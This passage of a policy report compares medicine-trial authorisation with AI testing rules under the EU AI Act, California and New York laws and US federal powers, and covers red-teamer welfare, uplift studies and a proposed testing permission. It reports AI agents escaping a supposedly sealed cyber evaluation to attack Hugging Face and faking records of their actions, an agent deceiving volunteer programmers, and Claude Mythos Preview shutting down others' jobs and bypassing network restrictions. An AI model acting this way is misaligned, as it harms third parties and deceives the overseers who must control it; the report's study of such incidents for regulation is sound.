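The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible and told the public the next day, so it could easily have met a five-day deadline. It is harder to say whether it had to meet one, because most of the agents ran on a research model that was not on the market. A deadline would not have helped during the preceding week, when OpenAI did not know what its agents had done.

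The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2026 as the start of full enforcement for new models and August 2027 for those on sale before August 2025. The Commission therefore could not fine developers during the first year the duties applied.

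### Permission to test high-risk systems

The closest European equivalent to clinical trial authorisation is Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which governs tests of "high-risk" AI systems in real-world conditions before they go on sale. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is intended for a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring or border control, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

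A company that has built software to rank job applicants must write a testing plan before trying it at a real employer. The plan must cover the test's purpose, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. The company sends it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the test will take place. That authority must approve both the test and the plan. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company can treat the test as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval.

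The company must also register the test in an EU database and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a legal representative there. It must tell the employer everything relevant to the decision to take part, and the two must agree who is responsible for what. Qualified people at both organisations must oversee the test. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by up to another six if it first notifies the authority and explains why.

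One condition has no counterpart in medicine, because a doctor cannot take back a dose. People must be able to reverse or disregard the software's predictions, recommendations and decisions. For example, an employer can ignore a ranking and read the applications again. This requirement rules out many of the most dangerous tests without anyone having to estimate their risk.

Applicants must consent before the software ranks them. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 61*, the company must explain:

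- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause
- the conditions of the test and how long it will last
- their right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage
- how to ask for the software's decision to be reversed or disregarded
- the test's registration number and whom to contact

The company must date and document the consent and give the applicant a copy. Anyone who withdraws can have their personal data deleted. The police can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Even then, the test must not harm the people involved, and the police must delete their data afterwards.

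The authority can still demand information and inspect without warning once the test has begun. Under Article 76 of the EU AI Act, it can suspend the test, end it or order changes after a serious incident, or if it has other grounds for thinking the company has broken the conditions. It must give its reasons and explain how the company can challenge the decision.

The company must report serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. It usually has 15 days to do so, but only 10 for a death (compared with seven in a British medicines trial) and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the cause until it has informed the authorities. It must also reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test until it has done so, and it is liable under European and national law for any damage.

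### How Article 60 differs from a clinical trial authorisation

Article 60 is a weaker check than British trial law in several respects. A medicine trial cannot start until the MHRA has authorised it and an ethics committee has given a favourable opinion. Article 60 requires only one approval, which is granted automatically if the authority doesn't respond in time. It doesn't add an ethical review, though any review required by other laws still applies. Volunteers in a medicine trial must also be told about its risks, while Article 61 mentions only "possible inconvenience".

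The two permissions also have different purposes. Britain extended trial authorisation to healthy volunteers to control experiments that companies could already run without it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's explanatory text, the EU created its testing procedure to speed up the development and sale of high-risk systems. A test that meets the conditions, including consent rules and other safeguards, does not count as putting the system into service, so a company can try the system on real people before it meets the Act's full requirements.

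In the EU, the procedure became applicable before the main duties on high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* confirms that it has applied since 2 August 2026. A set of amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Their official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones the main duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

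Article 60 was not postponed. Read literally, it means a company now needs approval to test recruitment software on applicants, but could sell the software without meeting the standards the test is meant to check. The provisions that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed, so a company might argue that Article 60 does not yet cover any system.

### What Article 60 leaves out

Article 60 would not have applied to the tests that went wrong in July 2026, since a frontier model does not count as high-risk just because it is powerful. A developer that built a recruitment tool on such a model would need approval to try it on applicants in France, but probably not to let a bank use the same model to look for security flaws, although a mistake at the bank could do far more damage.

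The Act's definition of real-world testing also excludes most evaluations. It covers temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A cyber evaluation measures the worst a model can do, usually in an environment that is supposed to be closed. OpenAI's agents reached the real world by escaping from such an environment. The definition depends on the company's intentions, so it does not cover an escape.

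*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* argues that the line between laboratory development and real-world testing is often blurred. For frontier models, the greater problem is that neither kind of test needs approval if the system is not high-risk. The Act exempts laboratory tests altogether and requires approval for real-world tests only of high-risk systems.

The July amendments widened the testing rules. Article 60 originally covered only the listed uses, and the amendments added medical devices and some other regulated products. A new Article 60a lets member states authorise tests of AI in a further group of products, including vehicles, aircraft and machinery. For these tests the company and the authority must agree on a plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. The requirement that decisions be reversible does not apply, presumably because some actions, such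 as a car braking, cannot be undone. Instead, national rules must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. None of these changes extends the permission to frontier models as such.

Member states set most of the penalties for breaking the testing rules. Under the amendments, the AI Office, part of the Commission, takes over enforcement for most systems built by the developer of the underlying model. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for breaking any applicable rule, and daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company obeys an order. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff, but only at premises in the Union.

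### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most duties in both laws apply to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both laws explicitly mention internal use, which is unusual.

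A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade human oversight. The developer must also review its assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months it must send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks it sees in using its models internally.

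California requires a developer to publish a report on a new model before it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. A limited pilot with business customers would normally count as deployment. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it, as in external red-teaming, does not. The developer does not need approval for any of these activities.

New York also requires a large developer to register by filing a statement with the state's financial regulator before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew the statement every two years. The register lists companies but not the models each company is using. Kwon and Casper note that California has no such register. Unlike New York's law, California's law protects employees who work on safety and raise concerns, and it requires developers to provide an anonymous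 channel for them.

California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York allows 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports must note whether the incident involved internal use.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In California it covers catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries that follow from stolen weights or a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so the duty to report it would depend on the deception category. The agents faked some records of their actions, but a developer could plausibly decide that a few crude fakes did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe.

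The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Early access and export controls in Washington

The US federal government has no frontier AI statute, but in 2026 it began to influence which models reached the public. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. It covers models that a company is about to release, so it might not have given officials access to OpenAI's research model.

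The government soon showed that it could also compel developers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

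If so, developers can only make an informed guess about what the licence requires. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding details of the framework in early November. In the UK, a sponsor whose medicine trial is refused receives reasons and can appeal, while a developer in the United States can't read the rules. Refusing voluntary access carries no stated penalty, but a wilful breach of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, a far heavier sanction than California's.

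The events of June show that a government can act against a frontier model within days if it is worried enough. They are weak evidence that export controls could serve as a testing permission, because customers already had access to the models. Export controls also concern who receives a technology, so an American company using its own model in the United States may not be exporting anything.

### Bills before Congress

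Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control, and developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody, so it would not cover internal use. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could use a dangerous model internally for years with little chance of detection.

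*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do more to regulate the period before release. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation even if the model was never for sale. The draft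 would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill would apply long before a model's release, but it would prohibit the work rather than set conditions for it.

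### The laws compared

| Law or power | Does it reach unreleased models? | Permission or disclosure? | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Testing is exempt; internal use in the EU is probably covered | Disclosure | 2 to 15 days | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Yes, but only high-risk systems | Permission | 2 to 15 days | Set by member states; €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office enforces |
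| California, SB 53 | Yes, if the developer uses them "extensively" | Disclosure | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, on the same test | Disclosure and registration | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days before release | Voluntary access | None made public | None stated |
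| US export controls | Used so far on models already available | Government order | No duty specific to AI incidents | 20 years in prison for a wilful breach |

### How internal use escapes

Kwon and Casper reviewed the European and state laws and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in January 2026, before the incidents of that summer, and found three gaps. One is that it is unclear what the laws cover. Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, so a developer cannot tell whether it is measured by the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Companies doing the same work may therefore report it early or call it research, depending on how cautious they are.

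Another gap comes from the timing of assessments. A product for sale has versions, and customers complain if it changes without warning. But a company can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that its developer assesses in January and alters throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the developer judged each change immaterial, it has nothing to disclose until the next quarterly summary.

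They also argue that internal use may have no clear starting point at which a regulator could step in, because staff gradually come to rely on a model. Claude Mythos Preview suggests this is not always true. Anthropic recorded the date on which internal use began, limited access for 24 hours and then decided to widen it. A law could have attached a requirement to that decision, though the gradual changes that followed would be harder to regulate.

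The remaining gap is that regulators do not know what to look for. Customers, journalists and competitors all examine a model once it is on sale, but until then officials depend on what the company tells them. Several laws let officials demand more information, but they first have to know that the model exists. The state laws also require only summaries, without the test data behind them, and give officials no independent way to check the summaries' accuracy.

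In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, propose a common format for these reports that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's code of practice. A developer would write a new report whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue in it why the model is safe to use. This would be clearly better than reporting on a fixed schedule, because the six weeks in which Mythos Preview was used internally before its announcement could fall entirely between two quarterly summaries.

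Such a report would contain much of what a regulator needs to decide on an application. But current laws don't require anyone to approve it, and the company that writes it has a stake in what it concludes. Maheshwari and colleagues write that regular, detailed reports may be "one of the few mechanisms available" to catch risks from internal use in time.

Kwon and Casper acknowledge two reasons for caution in closing the gaps. A model that helps to build its successor is doing both research and productive work, so a broad rule could burden useful experiments, while a narrow one would be easy to avoid. Developers also have secrets to protect, though this problem is more manageable because regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle confidential information.

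## Who is exposed in AI testing and whether they can consent

Before a volunteer in a medicine trial takes the first dose, a researcher has to explain the risks and ask for the volunteer's consent. Ethics review relies on researchers knowing in advance whom they might hurt, being able to tell those people about the danger, and accepting a refusal. An AI developer can meet these conditions for some of the people its testing exposes, such as the red-teamers it hires, but it cannot identify others until its model has already harmed them.

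### Employees

A developer can easily tell its own staff that a model is unreleased and what has gone wrong with it so far, but it is harder for staff to refuse to work with it. An engineer who avoids the company's main tool may fall behind colleagues who use it, and one person's refusal does not keep the model out of shared systems. For example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview shut down evaluation jobs at Anthropic that belonged to other users, who had played no part in the request it was handling.

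In the UK, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees' health, including mental health, safety and welfare as far as reasonably practicable. Employers must assess the risks of the work, but they don't need anyone's approval to begin it. The Act offers little protection against the harms developers' staff are known to have suffered so far, which are lost time and leaked work. It would matter more if a model controlled laboratory equipment or factory machinery.

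### Red-teamers and disturbing material

A red-teamer may have to make a model produce racist abuse or descriptions of sexual violence, read the result, record how harmful it is and start again. Content moderators see similar material on social media, but red-teamers also have to think of ways to create it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) calls this "interactional labor", because the red-teamer plays a malicious person in conversation with the model. Drawing on earlier research, it lists poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness to danger and moral injury (distress at acting against one's own values) as possible effects.

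Nobody knows how common these effects are. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who did content work for technology companies and interviewed 22, but only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. The evidence on moderators is stronger. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) cites documented cases of moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder and mental health problems that continued long after the work ended.

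One small experiment, reported in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect of red-teaming directly. The participants were 20 students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of universities in Seoul. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a public chatbot express this prejudice, and they succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts.

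The 20 participants' distress, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by an average of 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers usually consider a large effect. Participants also thought less well of their own group, although their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One of the five reported a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of disputing them. Yet 14 participants wanted more time, and many felt that they were protecting other people like them.

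The university's ethics board had approved the study. The researchers warned applicants about the content and excluded seven who showed signs of trauma. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and participants could stop at any time on full pay, as one did ten minutes early. Nobody reported lasting distress. The study had no comparison group and measured only immediate effects, so it cannot show what months of such work would do. But a quarter of the participants had worrying reactions after less than an hour, even though the researchers had excluded those most at risk. Professional red-teamers do this work for much longer, sometimes on models without safeguards.

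*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* suggests content warnings, breaks, mood checks, a right to opt out and a choice of topics, most of which would cost a developer little. The right to opt out matters most for consent, because a general warning on the first day cannot prepare someone for everything a model might produce. However, the right is less useful to workers who would lose their contract by using it.

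Many red-teamers are not full-time employees of the company whose model they test, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* notes that they may therefore lack benefits that would pay for mental healthcare. The 1974 Act also requires a British employer to protect people it does not employ from risks its work creates, so it can cover a contractor in Leeds but would not normally cover one in Nairobi. This gap matters because developers have sent distressing work abroad before. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that OpenAI used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic.

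### Testing for illegal images

In some red-teaming, testers may also commit a crime if they get a model to produce illegal material. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies cannot test whether a model will produce sexual images of children, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who have not consented without breaking the law or taking a serious legal risk. Developers therefore struggle to check whether their safeguards work.

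In November 2025 the Home Office tabled amendments to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The amendments would let ministers authorise particular people to run these tests without committing an offence. Ministers could attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They could also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament would have to approve the regulations that set up the scheme, but not each authorisation.

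The scheme is a very narrow testing permission for AI. It is necessary because the criminal law already forbids the activity, whereas no British law prohibits a developer from testing whether its model can help someone make a virus. The scheme shows that the government is willing to decide in advance who may run a dangerous AI test and on what terms. Ministers could use the conditions to protect testers' mental health and keep the images secure.

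### Volunteers who learn dangerous skills

To test whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, researchers run uplift studies, in which they give volunteers a related but safer task and compare those who have the model with those who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift study in a physical laboratory. The 153 volunteers were recruited in the Boston area and had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All had the internet, and a random half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

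The models made little difference to the main result. Four of the 77 volunteers with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. More of the volunteers with models grew human cells successfully (69 per cent against 55 per cent), though this could have been chance. So few people finished the core tasks that the study could easily have missed a real effect, and developers have since released far more capable models.

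A commercial ethics board approved the protocol and every change to it. The volunteers gave written consent, completed safety training and received an hourly wage, with a bonus for finishing. They could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had worked. The virus they made carried a gene for a glowing protein and is not known to cause disease.

This protects the volunteers well, but the greater danger was to everyone else, because a volunteer who learned to make viruses might later misuse the skill. Volunteers cannot accept that risk on other people's behalf. Under US federal rules on human research, ethics boards should not even consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Hong and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing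 the results and authorised publication. They also supplied the materials and equipment, so volunteers did not have to learn how to obtain them.

Uplift is easier to find in computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. As models get better at helping novices, an uplift study becomes more like training participants in the skill that worries the researchers.

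British universities normally require ethics review of research with human participants. Outside universities, the law requires it only for certain kinds of research, such as medicine trials and some studies of adults who lack capacity. A developer could therefore run an uplift study with healthy adults in the UK without applying to a committee. So could AISI, which uses such studies, according to the trade association techUK (2024). Even in academic research, *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a review of survey research on AI, found 20 papers that mentioned neither ethics approval nor informed consent, although some of the studies may have had both.

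### Pilot users and their customers

A bank invited to join a limited pilot can ask about the model's faults and refuse to take part. If it joins, it signs a contract and can keep the model away from its most important systems. In that sense it consents, although it may know much less about the model than the developer does. Even so, Anthropic left the partners in its Mythos Preview pilot to judge which uses were too risky.

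The bank's customers usually have no such choice. Under UK data protection law, the bank must tell them how it uses their personal data and assess high-risk uses beforehand, but it does not generally need their consent to try a new model. In a medicine trial, by contrast, a hospital's agreement to host the trial never replaces the consent of a patient who is able to give it.

Applying the medical consent rule to every pilot would be impractical. A large bank has millions of customers and changes its software constantly, so asking each customer about each change would produce forms that few people would read. Consent makes more sense when the model affects one person directly, for example by deciding on a loan. The European rules on testing high-risk systems take this approach with job applicants. When a bank uses a model to search its own systems for security flaws, customers cannot opt out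 of the test because their accounts all depend on those systems.

### People who never agreed to anything

Researchers sometimes know which outsiders they will affect and could ask them. *Public Discourse Sandbox* (2025) describes how University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on the discussion site Reddit for months, without telling Reddit or its users, to study whether the accounts could change people's opinions. An ordinary ethics committee could deal with such a study, because the forum's members were its subjects and the researchers chose not to tell them.

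The incidents of July 2026 are harder to fit into a system of consent. OpenAI did not plan to involve Hugging Face in its test, so it had no reason to ask the company's permission. AISI did not know which volunteer programmers its agent would try to deceive. Before the tests, the people at risk included almost anyone with a computer on the internet.

Asking everyone exposed to an AI test for consent would not work even if it were possible, because one refusal would stop the test. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 people would agree, and that each person decides independently. The chance that everyone would agree is about 37 per cent for 1,000 people and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 people.

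Medical researchers face a smaller version of this problem when they deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, because the infection could spread to other people. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that American rules set no specific limit on the risk to these bystanders and do not require their consent. The paper argues that this is hard to defend because a bystander's health matters as much as a volunteer's.

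Some ethicists want researchers to seek consent from the people or communities at risk. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes another solution, which is to isolate the volunteers until they are no longer infectious and so reduce the risk to outsiders almost to zero. The volunteers bear the burden of isolation, and they have agreed to it. An AI developer could similarly run a dangerous test on computers with no internet connection. The test would be slower and less realistic, but the developer would bear most of those drawbacks.

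The 1974 Act already gives outsiders some protection, because employers have a duty that covers the health and safety of people they do not employ. If a careless AI test in London disabled a hospital's computers and patients suffered, the employer might have broken this duty. The duty would not normally cover stolen data or damage to a business. The Act also does not require the employer to show anyone its plans before the test.

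### How the law treats genetically modified medicines

British law requires a permission to protect people outside the trial when a trial medicine contains a genetically modified organism. Many gene therapies use an altered virus to carry a new gene into a patient's cells. The patient may release some of the virus in saliva or urine, and a nurse or relative could come into contact with it. Pan UK PWG for ATMPs' *Gene Therapy Guidance* (2024), which NHS pharmacists use, explains that most gene therapies count as genetically modified organisms, although some mRNA and gene-edited treatments do not.

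Oxford University Hospitals tells researchers that, besides the usual trial approvals, they need either an approved risk assessment for "contained use" or a licence for "deliberate release".

Contained use of a genetically modified organism means that barriers, such as sealed rooms and waste-handling procedures, limit its contact with the outside world. The researchers assess what the organism could do if it escaped and place the work in one of four risk classes. A local safety committee reviews the assessment, and work in the two highest classes also needs written consent from the authorities. *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* (vLex, 2014) defines an accident as a significant unintended release that is hazardous to human health or the environment. The definition applies whether or not the person at risk is in the trial.

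If the barriers cannot contain the genetically modified organism, for example when patients go home while still shedding the virus, the trial needs a consent for deliberate release. In England the environment department, Defra, handles these applications. Defra's *25 R50 01 Decision Letter*, which grants one recent consent, apparently for a clinical trial, requires the holder to carry out the release as the application describes, tell ministers about any operational change at least a week in advance, and report adverse effects on the subjects. Outsiders cannot veto a release, but anyone can look up the approved sites in Defra's *Genetically Modified Organisms*.

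This is a better model than consent for the most dangerous AI tests, because the authorities judge what could escape and whom it could hurt, whether or not those people can be identified. The two routes also match the two kinds of cyber test that went wrong in July. OpenAI meant its test to be closed, so a reviewer would mainly have asked whether the barriers would hold. AISI intentionally gave its agents internet access, which is closer to a deliberate release. Under a similar law, AISI would have had to justify that access to somebody else before the test began.

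The comparison has limits. Biologists can often estimate how long a modified virus survives outside the body and whether it can reproduce there. Developers cannot predict as well what an agent will do on the internet, and an agent, unlike a virus, may search for a gap in its barriers. A public list of sites is useful to people who live near a hospital, but it would be less useful for AI because an agent in a San Francisco data centre can reach a server in Leeds as easily as one next door. An AI version of the law would also have to count damage to data and property, since most known harm has been of that kind.

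The additional permission also takes time. In July 2020 the European Union decided that trials of Covid-19 medicines containing modified organisms could go ahead without the usual prior environmental assessment or consent. The *Competent Authority Policy Statement* from HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, explains the effect on its rules. Governments may feel the same pressure to waive an AI permission when they believe a rival country is ahead.

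### Whether AI testing needs an ethics committee

Existing rules may never require researchers to show a dangerous AI test to an ethics committee. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap?* notes that these committees traditionally review only research on human subjects. A cyber evaluation has no human subjects, though strangers may become subjects if an agent writes to them. A committee for AI could have a wider remit that covers people outside the test. Its lay members might also ask simple questions that specialists overlook, such as who will be awake to stop the agents if something goes wrong.

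*Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a half-day workshop in March 2024, where researchers and committee members discussed how the University of Oxford's ethics committees should handle AI research. Participants thought the existing principles and structures were sound, but that committees needed specialist advisers and training. Oxford has begun to set up an advisory panel and a register of AI studies. The workshop drew on a single university and did not consider tests of unreleased frontier models, so it is better evidence about ordinary academic research than about testing by developers.

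Speed was one of the workshop's main worries, since researchers may want to switch to a better AI technique after the committee approves a study but before it starts. Frontier developers move even faster. Anthropic took 24 hours to decide on wider internal use of Mythos Preview, while British ethics committees aim for 14 days on their fast-track service for phase 1 trials. The workshop suggested a "rolling review", in which a committee returns to a project as it changes. It also warned against treating every project as high-risk merely because it uses AI. Reading hundreds of harmless applications would leave a committee less time for the few dangerous ones.

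Capture is a more serious problem, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to. Such links arise even in careful work, such as the trial by Hong and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, helped fund the study and had a representative on the board that authorised publication. The researchers say that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. A public authority appoints the members of medicine trial committees, so an AI committee that a developer appoints and pays would be less independent than those committees.

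An independent committee can still miss the main danger, as the Northwick Park trial showed. A committee reviewing AI tests could spend its time on consent forms for red-teamers and miss a poorly isolated test environment.

The hardest objection concerns catastrophic risk. Consent justifies a risk because the person taking it has chosen it, so no one can consent to the risk of a pandemic on everyone else's behalf. People also disagree about how much weight to give remote disasters. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* reports interviews in which one scientist considered the risk to outsiders mostly academic where the disease was already common, while another researcher stressed unlikely but severe outcomes. A committee of five has no obvious authority to settle that disagreement for the whole population. Kerasidou and colleagues found that university committees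 struggle to judge even the broader social effects of research, and suggested that other bodies might do this better.

This is a good reason not to let an ethics committee approve such a test by itself, but the committee could still have a veto, as in medicine trials. An AI committee could protect red-teamers and volunteers, while a regulator that answers to Parliament could judge the danger to the public.

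UK law bans gene therapy trials that alter the germ line, so no reviewing body can approve one, even if the participant consents. The ban protects future children, who have had no say. On the same grounds, Parliament could ban certain AI tests, such as releasing a self-copying agent onto the open internet to see how far it spreads.

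## What an AI testing permission would consist of

A permission for AI tests that Parliament does not ban would need the same elements as a clinical trial authorisation. The law would have to specify who must apply and what they must submit, set a deadline for the reviewer, define stages of exposure, and require developers to report harm and stop testing. Medicines law has provisions for all of this that could serve as a template, but *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why some of them may not suit AI.

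Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call the combination of required tests and a state veto "approval regulation". They say it works for medicines because a molecule stays the same from one test to the next, regulators know which companies are running trials, and scientists know which harms to look for and how to measure them. They doubted that frontier AI met these conditions, but thought policy experiments and better tests might change that.

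Their argument is mostly about approval before release, but they also ask whether some kinds of development should need it. An unreleased model on a company's servers is still worth stealing, whereas a failed drug on a shelf endangers hardly anyone.

### What would trigger the duty to apply

AI development has no single event that marks the start of danger as clearly as the first dose does in a medicine trial. A law could use any of five triggers for requiring permission, and the incidents of 2026 suggest what each would have caught.

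| Trigger | What it would have caught in 2026 | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Probably most of the models involved | Smaller models that developers improve after training |
| A dangerous capability in tests | Models that had already shown they could attack networks | The first test to reveal the capability |
| Safeguards switched off | OpenAI's and AISI's cyber tests | Anthropic's everyday use of Claude Mythos Preview |
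| Number of users | Anthropic's company-wide use of the same model | OpenAI's research model, which only a few staff used |
| Access to the internet | AISI's test, which had it by design | OpenAI's test, which OpenAI believed it had sealed |

Kwon and Casper describe a choice between functional and mechanical triggers. A functional trigger depends on what the model does, such as important work for the company or tasks that involve sensitive systems. It is based on the activity that matters, but regulators have to rely on the developer's description of that activity. A mechanical trigger, such as a limit on the total computing power used to run the model, is easier to check but will sometimes catch harmless work and miss dangerous work.

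A law could combine the two. A developer would have to register any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would then need permission to run the model without its usual safeguards, connect it to the internet, use it for the company's real work or give it to outsiders. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers approval at three different points: training, publishing a model's weights and giving customers access. None of these covers a developer's own use of its model.

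Such a threshold would catch some low-risk models, but registering them is a small burden. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so the regulator would also need the power to add smaller models to the register.

A regulator would still have to find out that a model exists, which Kwon and Casper found to be a difficulty with existing laws. Carpenter and Ezell suggest a partial solution. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the company supplying it can usually tell that one is being trained, so the law could require suppliers to report large training runs. This would not work for a developer that owns its data centres and hides what it does there.

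### Testing before anyone knows the danger

Developers find out whether a model is dangerous by testing it, and the test may be the most dangerous thing they do with it. If they needed permission only for models already shown to be able to attack networks, the test that first showed this ability would not need permission.

Medicines law avoids this problem by requiring authorisation for every new compound, including those that turn out to be harmless. An AI law could do the same by relying on facts the developer knows in advance, such as the scale of training and the safeguards it plans to switch off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in such a system. Developers would first notify the government of planned training runs. Later they would have to submit risk assessments, and eventually they might need approval for particular runs, as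 companies already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

The first permission could cover sealed tests only. The regulator would assume the new model was at least as capable as the developer's best existing one, and would mainly judge the barriers around it. The results would then support an application for wider use. But OpenAI thought its test environment was sealed too, so a developer would have to show that its barriers work, for instance by having an independent team attack them before the new model is tested.

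An AI testing permission would have to apply before training ends, because developers now train models by letting them practise tasks with tools, and Claude Mythos Preview sometimes bypassed network restrictions during that practice.

### What the application would contain

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a template. It sorts the necessary information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For OpenAI's ExploitGym test, an application on these lines would have covered four things that turned out to matter in July: what earlier models could do, the plan to run tens of thousands of agents, the decision to switch off the classifiers and leave the agents' reasoning unmonitored, and who could stop or restart the test.

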